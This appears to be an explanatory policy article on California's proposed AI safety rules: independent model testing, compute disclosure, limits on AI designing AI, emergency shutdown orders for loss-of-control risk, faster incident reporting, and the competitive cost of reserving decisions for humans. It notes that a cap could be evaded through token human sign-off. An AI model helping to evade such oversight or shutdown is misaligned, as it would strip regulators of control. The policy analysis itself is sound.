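Newsom asked for stronger rules after the break-ins of summer 2026. The resulting report, dated November 16, proposes that the state set safety standards and that independent organizations test models during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The testers would also have to give regulators their findings without redactions, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI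 models*. This would avoid one of the main weaknesses of METR's public assessment.

One proposal would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and another would let the state limit the use of AI to design AI, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Pistillo and colleagues write that the report recommends mandatory reporting of automation levels.

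A cap's effect would depend heavily on how the law defined it. Random Lengths News describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". If the law used those words, a company might escape the cap by having one employee approve each design, even if that employee barely understood it. A requirement to disclose computing power would be harder to avoid this way, because an employee's approval doesn't change how many chips the agents used.

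The state could also order an immediate shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. A developer could challenge the order in court but would have to comply in the meantime. UA.News reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and to lift the order once the danger passed.

Companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. The state might assign auditors to companies itself to keep the auditors independent. According to CalMatters, a METR employee told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so they can keep working with them.

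None of these proposals is law. The legislature can take up new bills from December 7. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a similar bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, after several of the largest developers strongly opposed it.

Several bills are also pending in Congress. Pistillo and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, which would require companies to publish safety frameworks and let the Secretary of Commerce act in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act would give emergency powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security. A Senate bill from 2025 would have the Department of Energy run a program to test advanced AI and recommend ways to contain it. Another bill, introduced in August 2026, is the most clearly aimed at internal research because it would monitor self-improving AI systems. Pistillo and colleagues find that the existing and proposed frameworks largely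 don't require specific information about handoff. CalMatters considered federal regulation unlikely because President Trump wants faster AI development.

### When a limit helps a rival

Limits on one company can help its competitors, and so can disclosure. Chan and colleagues rate figures on the use of computing power as highly sensitive because they reveal a company's resources and how productive its research is. They suggest reporting such figures to governments in confidence, possibly combined into totals for the whole industry. Totals protect little when there are only a few companies. For example, if two companies report, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

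Decisions reserved for humans, like other human steps, take up a larger share of the total time as the rest of the research gets faster. Suppose a company does research for 345 days of the year and pauses it for the other 20, two days for each of ten reserved decisions. A rival that reserved no decisions would finish the same research in 345 days, about 6% faster. If agents then sped up both companies' research tenfold, the company would need about 55 days and the rival about 35, making the rival 58% faster.

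A company that reserves some decisions for people could lose less time by continuing other projects while they decide. A rule that also bound its rival would remove the rival's advantage from not waiting, but a state can't easily bind a developer in another country. A company might therefore accept a list of reserved decisions now, while the delays matter little, and want to drop it once research speeds up.
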